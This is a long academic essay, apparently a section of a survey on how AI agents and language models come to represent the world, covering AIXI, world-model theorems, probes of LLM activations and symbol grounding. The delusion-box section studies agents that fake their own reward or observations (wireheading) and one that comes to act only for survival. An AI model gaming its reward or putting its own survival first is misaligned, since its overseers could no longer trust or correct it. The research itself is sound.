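AIXI exchanges actions and inputs with its environment, but the calculation that chooses its actions happens outside that environment. Ring and Orseau call this assumption strong and unrealistic. A real thermostat hangs on the wall of the room it measures, and a candle can warm or melt it. The computer running Armstrong's robot would also give off heat, which might raise the temperature the robot records.

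AIXI could learn some of this from its inputs. If its readings rose whenever it used a certain motor, programs that included this effect would gain weight. But AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can contain a complete copy of it. The formula also assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action, which is false if a fire can destroy the machine.

One reply is that the mathematics can already represent something like death. Leike and Hutter allow environments that stop producing inputs, and they mention the agent's death as a possible interpretation. Such environments can represent an abrupt end, but not a fault that leaves the agent running with a damaged program. AIXI also has little evidence about what might destroy it, because its inputs have never stopped before.

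Ring and Orseau go further by placing the agent's code in the environment, which can read and change it. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does the same with memory, so the environment can alter an agent's record of past readings. In some of these environments, only truly random behaviour is optimal. These models are improvements, but in the first, an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the agent's code, so the agent's computation takes no time and does not heat its surroundings.

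### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's work shows why Armstrong needed to stipulate that his robot was highly motivated to record the right temperature. They give an agent access to a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can change the agent's inputs however the agent chooses. A thermostat with such a box could set its own temperature reading to 20 degrees in any weather. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that reason in the same way as AIXI but have different aims.

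The reinforcement-learning agent, which is AIXI or close to it, tries to maximise reward. Because reward is part of its input, it can use the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the reward it expects without using the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

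The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible. Its formula defines the goal by what it observes, so it will use the box to produce the right observations whenever this is quicker than changing the world. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can and learns nothing about the world from signals it has written itself.

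These four agents would have very different temperature variables. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations, so nothing inside them can keep tracking the room's temperature as it changes. The reinforcement-learning agent has to change only its reward and can leave the thermometer's signal alone, so it could still estimate the temperature well even though its reward no longer depends on the temperature. The knowledge-seeking agent continues to observe the world, but it prefers whatever it finds hardest to predict, which may not be the temperature.

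If the environment can also damage the agents' code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It would then attend to the temperature if heat could destroy its hardware. Ring and Orseau argued for most of these results rather than proving them rigorously, and they assumed agents with unlimited computing power. But the basic point also applies to ordinary systems. For example, an office worker who gets a bonus for low thermometer readings has a reason to put the thermometer in the refrigerator.

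One solution is to calculate an agent's success from its model of the world instead of from its inputs. Using the box would then achieve nothing, because the model would show that the room was still cold. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach against the objection that it requires an accurate model, arguing that an agent without one has worse problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. This is a good answer, but someone still has to identify the room's temperature within the model, and do so again whenever the model changes.

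Armstrong's robot must already have solved this problem, because a robot motivated to record the correct temperature needs a goal that concerns the temperature of the room, not the thermometer or its own records. Armstrong can assume such a goal when he asks how well the robot's X would match x. But the robot can't help explain how a state comes to be about temperature, because its goal is already about temperature.

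### Behaviour that requires a model of the world

The robot's inner workings may matter less if any competent agent must have a model of its surroundings. Two theorems support a version of this claim. Both are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which allows the "model" to be a switch that never moves.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables cause others. The decision affects the agent's score but not the environment. Someone changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at one value or shifting all its values, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do nearly as well as possible after every such change to any of the variables, and after random mixtures of changes. The best decision must also depend on the environment. In almost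 all such cases, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causes and probabilities behind its score, including variables that it never observes. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and if the agent falls slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets each evening on whether a room is warm or cold, without seeing a thermometer, and gets a point for each correct bet. Someone tells it that a powerful heater will make the room warm with probability p and will otherwise stay off. An optimal agent switches its bet from "cold" to "warm" once the probability of a warm room exceeds 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.375, the room must be warm on 20% of evenings when the heater is off, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The proof of the theorem uses many such switching points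 to recover the whole causal model.

The theorem connects the width of E with what an agent must contain. An agent that judges the room correctly when the sun moves, someone changes the sensor or a child brings a candle needs information about how these things affect the reading. A thermostat has no such information and fails when these things change. However, the theorem applies only to agents that succeed under a very large set of changes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

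Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The agent receives goals that can involve up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate that one can recover from the agent's choices, then

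|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent usually has to choose the more probable way, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities. The same procedure works for any such agent and environment, and it uses only the agent's choices, not its internal states.

Suppose that turning on the heating warms a room by one degree with probability 0.8. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps with δ = 0.2, the error in this probability is at most 0.063. For an event with a probability of 0.01, such as a child arriving with a candle, the limit is 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet the standard without containing any information that such visits happen.

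In experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal at all its goals while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. A simple thermostat is also excluded, because it has only one goal and cannot be given another.

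The recovery procedure partly answers the worry that an outside interpreter supplies the content. It starts with no information about how the environment works, so whatever it recovers must come from the agent's behaviour, unlike the match with the waterfall. But it does not show whether the agent uses anything as a representation. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Ramsey could accept the theorem and still describe the agent as an elaborate relay.

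The theorem also assumes part of what a theory of grounding must explain. The agent in the 2025 paper sees the true state of the environment, so it does not have to infer the room's temperature from the thermometer's reading. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment, which is closer to the situation of someone reading a thermometer. In the 2024 paper, the agent may not observe the room directly, but the variables are still fixed in advance, and the score depends on them. Neither theorem explains why an internal state stands for one of these variables instead of another quantity that always accompanies it.

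Error is another difficulty. Both theorems recover a model close to the truth because they assume that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong about the world. For example, an agent that had learned about heating in a house with a broken radiator might reveal a false model of a house where the radiator works. This is much closer to misrepresentation, but this version of the theorem assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

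## Neural networks and other learning systems

The theorems about world models show what an agent must contain if it succeeds. Researchers can also examine the internal workings of a trained system.

### An agent that finds hidden variables

In *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent small enough to inspect completely. Its world contains 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three sizes and three electric charges. The agent perceives only a number from 1 to 27 that identifies the object. It then predicts the result of one of six experiments, such as hanging the object from a spring or moving it past a compass. Two of the experiments depend on mass, two on size and two on charge, and each has three possible results. The agent gets a reward for a correct prediction, and a random guess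 is right a third of the time.

The agent consists of three layers of nodes, which Eva and colleagues call clips. There are 27 clips for the objects, 18 for the predictions, and nine in the middle that have no meaning at the start. To make a prediction, the agent hops at random from the object's clip to a middle clip, and from there to a prediction. If the connection from clip i to clip j has the weight hᵢⱼ, the probability of that hop is

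P(j|i) = hᵢⱼ / Σ hᵢₖ,

where the sum runs over every clip k that i connects to. All the weights start at 1, and a reward strengthens the two connections that led to it. An agent could go on collecting rewards by repeating one prediction it had already learned, so a "boredom" rule makes it move on to experiments whose results it can't yet predict. After 5 million rounds, the agents were right at least 90% of the time.

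Eva and colleagues then used two methods to test whether the middle clips stood for mass, size and charge. The first method examines the connections from the objects. If three clips stand for light, medium and heavy, every object should connect strongly to one of them and weakly to the other two, so the researchers scored every possible set of middle clips on how well it fit this pattern. The second method works backwards from the experiments. Clips that predict what happens when an object hangs from a spring should also predict what happens when something hits it, because both results depend on mass, but they should be of little use for predicting what the compass does. In one agent that the researchers examined closely, the second method gave three sets of three clips, and two of these were also the clearest sets by the first method. The table gives the averages over 20 agents.

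| Feature of the simulated world | True value | Value read from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | 3 | 3.00 ± 0.32 |
| Experiments that depend on each variable | 2 | 2.05 ± 0.30 |
| Values of each variable, from connections to objects | 3 | 3.03 ± 0.19 |
| Values of each variable, from connections to predictions | 3 | 2.73 ± 0.29 |
| Middle clips that best represent some value | 9 | 7.65 ± 0.57 |

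The method based on the objects meets Armstrong's condition that one should choose X by its role in the system, without looking at how well it matches x, because someone could apply the method without knowing that the objects had masses. The word "mass" still comes from people, and a sceptic could say that the three clips stand only for how an object behaves in two particular experiments. Eva and colleagues concede a version of this point, saying that if only one experiment depended on each variable, the middle clips would just copy its results and nobody would have a reason to say they stood for something hidden.

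The researchers also helped the agents considerably. They supplied nine middle clips, the number of variables multiplied by the number of values. In preliminary tests, fewer clips hindered the agents significantly, and more clips slowed learning slightly. The researchers also made each experiment test only one variable and always give the same result for the same object.

To test the agents in a new situation, the researchers withheld all feedback about one combination of object and experiment. Simpler agents with no middle layer remained at chance on that combination, although they had learned the others much faster. The agents with a middle layer were right 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An agent that has never had feedback on hanging object 14 from the spring may still have learned from hitting object 14 to connect it to the "heavy" clip,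 and from other objects that this clip leads to a high reading on the spring.

The simpler agents were bound to fail because one experiment cannot affect their prediction for another. Their failure therefore matters less than the 69% result, which shows that the middle clips contribute to correct predictions in a case that training never rewarded. This is better evidence of representation than a match with mass alone. But the new case combined a familiar object with a familiar experiment. The agent could only guess about a 28th object, because it would have no learned connections to use.

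### Reading a network's activations

Only one clip is active at a time in these agents, whereas a neural network spreads information over thousands of numbers. Nobody can tell what these numbers stand for just by looking at them. A large language model, for instance, converts each word or part of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation. It uses the last vector to assign a probability to every possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The numbers the model calculates along the way are its activations.

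A probe is a separate, usually much smaller model that researchers train to read something from the activations. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the probe receives the activations but not the text that produced them. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the language model many sentences that they know to be true or false, record the activations, and adjust the probe until it can tell the two groups apart. A simple probe calculates the probability that a sentence is true as

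p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The expression w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers have used probes to read whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and where the pieces are in a game of Othello.

A probe can make the same kind of mistake as a classifier whose only examples of cats are black. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using examples such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were highly accurate on similar sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences was negative. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the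 layer and the training method. Accuracy remained poor even when the probes had some training on other negative sentences.

The probes had evidently learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. It may have been something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" do so with or without "not". A probe that relied on a feature unaffected by negation would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, so it would be right about exactly one of the two. Negative sentences are easy to add to the training data, but other features, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online, are much harder to separate from truth. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth value they are sure of, and most of the true ones also have these features. The errors were in the probes' classifications, so they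 don't show that the language model itself failed to distinguish truth from falsehood.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The later layers may not use it, just as a thermostat's switch does not respond to the tiny fluctuations from which an engineer could detect a kettle. Activations in the early layers also still contain most of the information in the text, so a powerful probe might work out the answer itself. Its accuracy would then partly measure its own ability, which is why calculations of usable information depend on the choice of probe.

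Researchers can test whether a language model uses the information encoded in its activations by changing them and watching the output. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If changing the activations that mark the word as plural makes "is" more likely instead, the model was using them. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, then altered the activations that seemed to encode truth or falsehood and checked whether its answers got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more indirect test, in which someone asks the model what to take on a rainy day. If pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model is using the supposed belief for something other than reporting it. Even this result isn't conclusive unless the intervention changes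 nothing else, since the same activations may also encode the sentence's topic or tone.

### Criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers have tried to say what a pattern of activations must do, besides being readable, to count as a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a pattern represents some property of a network's input:

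1. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it causes later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. The account explains the model's failures as well as its successes, and it fits Shea's theory, which Harding draws on.

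The criteria are fairly easy to meet. The bend in a thermostat's strip carries information about the room's temperature, the thermostat uses it, and on a sunny morning it can put the switch in the position for a warm room when the room is cold. Ramsey could add that a gun's firing pin also meets the criteria, since it can move when nobody has pulled the trigger. Harding offers them only as parts that any theory of representation is likely to need, not as a complete definition.

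*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the criteria tie every representation to one particular task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general and so less useful in explanations. If a model uses the same activations to translate a sentence and to summarise it, one would like to say simply that it represents the subject as plural, rather than that it does so once for translation and again for summaries. The objection is reasonable for a general theory, but in a particular experiment naming the task helps for the same reason as naming E, because two researchers who disagree may have different tasks in mind.

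The choice of task also determines what counts as an error. The first stage of training a language model rewards it only for predicting text. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a model that predicts text well is not misrepresenting anything by its own standards, even if an interpreter thinks otherwise. For example, if a popular myth appears on thousands of websites, a model that continues a sentence with the myth has predicted the text correctly, but it would be wrong if its task were to answer questions.

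Herrmann and Levinstein have a partial reply. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model may track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. If it does, then on a theory like Neander's the relevant activations could have the function of responding to truth, and they would be wrong about the myth even though the prediction was right. Experiments are needed to find out whether any actual model works this way.

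Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model has had every opportunity to learn. Coherence requires it to be consistent across logically related statements and paraphrases. For example, if it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text.

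None of these is enough alone. The probes that failed on negative sentences had been accurate, and a feature such as "most Westerners believe this" could be fairly coherent without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction of truth in the activations seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

Uniformity is the hardest of the four criteria to justify as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a representation that changed form from one topic to the next would be of little use to researchers. They chose accuracy over reasonableness for a similar reason, although a model trained entirely on lies might have beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence but almost all false. Like McCarthy's criteria for thermostats, theirs are meant to identify when talking about belief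 is useful to someone. A model that failed them might still have beliefs that nobody yet knew how to read.

### Language models and the world

These criteria apply to activations. An older dispute is about whether a model that has learned only from text can mean anything by its words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it cannot. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the two. It has never been on land, so in their view it does not know what the messages are about.

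Harnad similarly argues in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* that understanding can come only from "bottom-up sensorimotor grounding". The system must be able to deal with the things its words refer to just as well as a person can, and not only in a short test. It can then learn its other words from definitions. Harnad considers language models tools, like dictionaries, that are useful because their users are grounded. He also doesn't think that combining one with a robot is a halfway solution, and compares the result to a toddler robot armed with a dictionary.

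In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply that knowing about something in the world does not require direct contact with it. They follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that existing knowledge is as good a source of evidence for new knowledge as the senses are. Astronomers know the temperature at the centre of the Sun from theory and other people's measurements, though nobody has felt it. Centuries of writing record such knowledge, so the patterns in text depend on the world, and a model that learns these patterns can acquire some of that knowledge.

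This is a good argument against requiring a sensory connection for every word, but Harnad requires one only for enough words to define the others, and the astronomer has felt heat and read thermometers. Gomes and Shyam answer that nobody has pure, direct access to the world, and that people built up their knowledge by solving coordination problems when their languages began. The history of the thermometer supports them, since people who learn about degrees today don't need to repeat Regnault's experiments. The remaining dispute is whether each new learner needs some contact with the world or whether earlier people's contact is enough.

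Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can be enough to ground a learner's representations if it connects the learner to the world in the right way. They first point out that a language model gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors reflect how people use the words and are not arbitrary in the way Harnad's symbols are. But these are still relations between words, so Harnad's problem arises again for vectors.

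"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five often-confused kinds of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. It argues that the problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it stands for, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A model trained to match pictures with captions learns which pictures and words occur together, but this need not connect its states to things any more than training on text does.

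Coelho Mollo and Millière think that grounding depends on a causal history of the right kind, and that some language models have one, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, people rate them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that some models may achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback. They do not claim that any model understands language.

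Function theories show how such a history could matter. Suppose raters prefer correct answers about how hot an oven should be. An internal variable that tracks the right temperature will improve the ratings, so training will strengthen it. On these theories, it will then have the function of tracking something outside the text. However, raters reward answers they believe or like, so their approval causes the strengthening more directly than the truth does. If they all shared a mistaken belief about ovens, training would strengthen a variable that tracked the mistake.

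*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that language models get around the problem of grounding without solving even part of it. It argues that people have structured text through their own contact with the world, and that a language model inherits this structure without acquiring any ability to ground words for itself. On this view, even a partial solution would require a system to form its own connections to the world, however limited, as a robot can.

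The objection identifies a real difference, but it doesn't show that inherited states have no content. A person may have inherited a fear of heights through evolution, and the fear is still about heights. The objection is stronger when applied to what a system can do when the world changes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, develops this point without denying that language models have content. A text-only model can benefit from corrections that people made before they wrote the text it learned from, but once training is over, a new fact cannot affect its answers. Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair new errors corrective control, and argues that it requires current and sufficiently independent sources of evidence.

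Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It may come from a calibrated instrument with records that would reveal a fault, or from a language model that has learned what such reports usually look like. The sentence means the same thing and might be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained less lead.

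By this standard, a thermostat and a text-only language model have opposite deficiencies. The thermostat's strip responds to the room's current temperature, but the thermostat has no second source to check it against. The model contains far more information about temperature, including the fact that sunshine can make a thermometer read too high, but it can't determine how warm any particular room is today. A model connected to two thermometers could detect a difference between their readings and use information from its training text to find the cause. Reynolds expects each addition to help only with certain tasks. Access to records should help when the answer is on record, and running a program should help to find mistakes in it, whereas human ratings should improve the tone of a conversation before they improve its truth. These predictions have to be tested by experiment, and Reynolds thinks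 the account should be judged by how well it predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks.

### Armstrong's forecast and the physics of 1904

In a 2020 essay on symbol grounding, Armstrong suspected that the GPT series of language models, whose symbols he considered almost certainly ungrounded, would level off at or near the highest current human ability. A model could in principle predict text by simulating people and their surroundings from physics upwards, but he thought the existing models were using a much simpler model of how people write. As long as that method worked, training would not push them towards the full simulation, so they would learn to write like people without learning more about the world than people had written down.

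Armstrong proposed testing whether GPT-3 or one of its successors could produce special and general relativity if given all the physics papers written up to 1904, perhaps excluding those of Hendrik Lorentz, who had anticipated some of the mathematics of special relativity. He would be extremely surprised if the model succeeded, because he thought that only a model with a grounded understanding of physics could do it.

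The argument assumes that a model of writers is simpler than a model of what they write about. This is plausible for small talk, but less so for a table of laboratory measurements, where the best way to predict the next number may be to learn the law that connects them. A model can also combine what many specialists have written, so one that only matched the best humans in every field could do more than any individual.

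Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2023 that language models performed at a human level on many linguistic tasks and better than people on some. By 2026, the leading systems could solve research problems in mathematics that few specialists can. Neither these successes nor the systems' failures show whether models that learn only by imitating text are limited to near human ability, as Armstrong suspected, because developers no longer rely on text alone. They now use reinforcement learning and human ratings, which he mentioned as possible sources of pressure to exceed that limit. For example, rewarding a system when its proof passes a mechanical check encourages it to go beyond what people have written. Developers also train systems on images and let them run programs and look things up.

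The relativity test also won't work on these systems, because their training text discusses relativity. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would be a better candidate, but it might fail simply for lack of text. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words, and nineteenth-century physics papers contain only a tiny fraction of that, so the model would have to learn language from other old books. Researchers would also have to remove modern prefaces and catalogue notes from the training text, and people who know about relativity could give away the answer through their ratings or the wording of their questions.

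Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. A model's failure to find special relativity would not show that its symbols were ungrounded, because almost none of the physicists of 1904 found it either, and they had eyes, hands and laboratories. Einstein did no new experiments for his 1905 paper. He reinterpreted results and equations that were largely in print, which a system limited to text might in principle do. Success would be strong evidence that a model can learn to extend knowledge from text alone, but Harnad could still deny that its words meant anything to it.

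A more modest test would resemble the one that Eva and colleagues gave their agents. Researchers could train a model on old reports of experiments, leaving out every report of one result, and ask the model to predict that result. There are many suitable results, and an ordinary physicist of the time could easily have predicted most of them. Researchers could therefore compare the model's score with a human's, and a failure would be much more informative than a failure to invent relativity.
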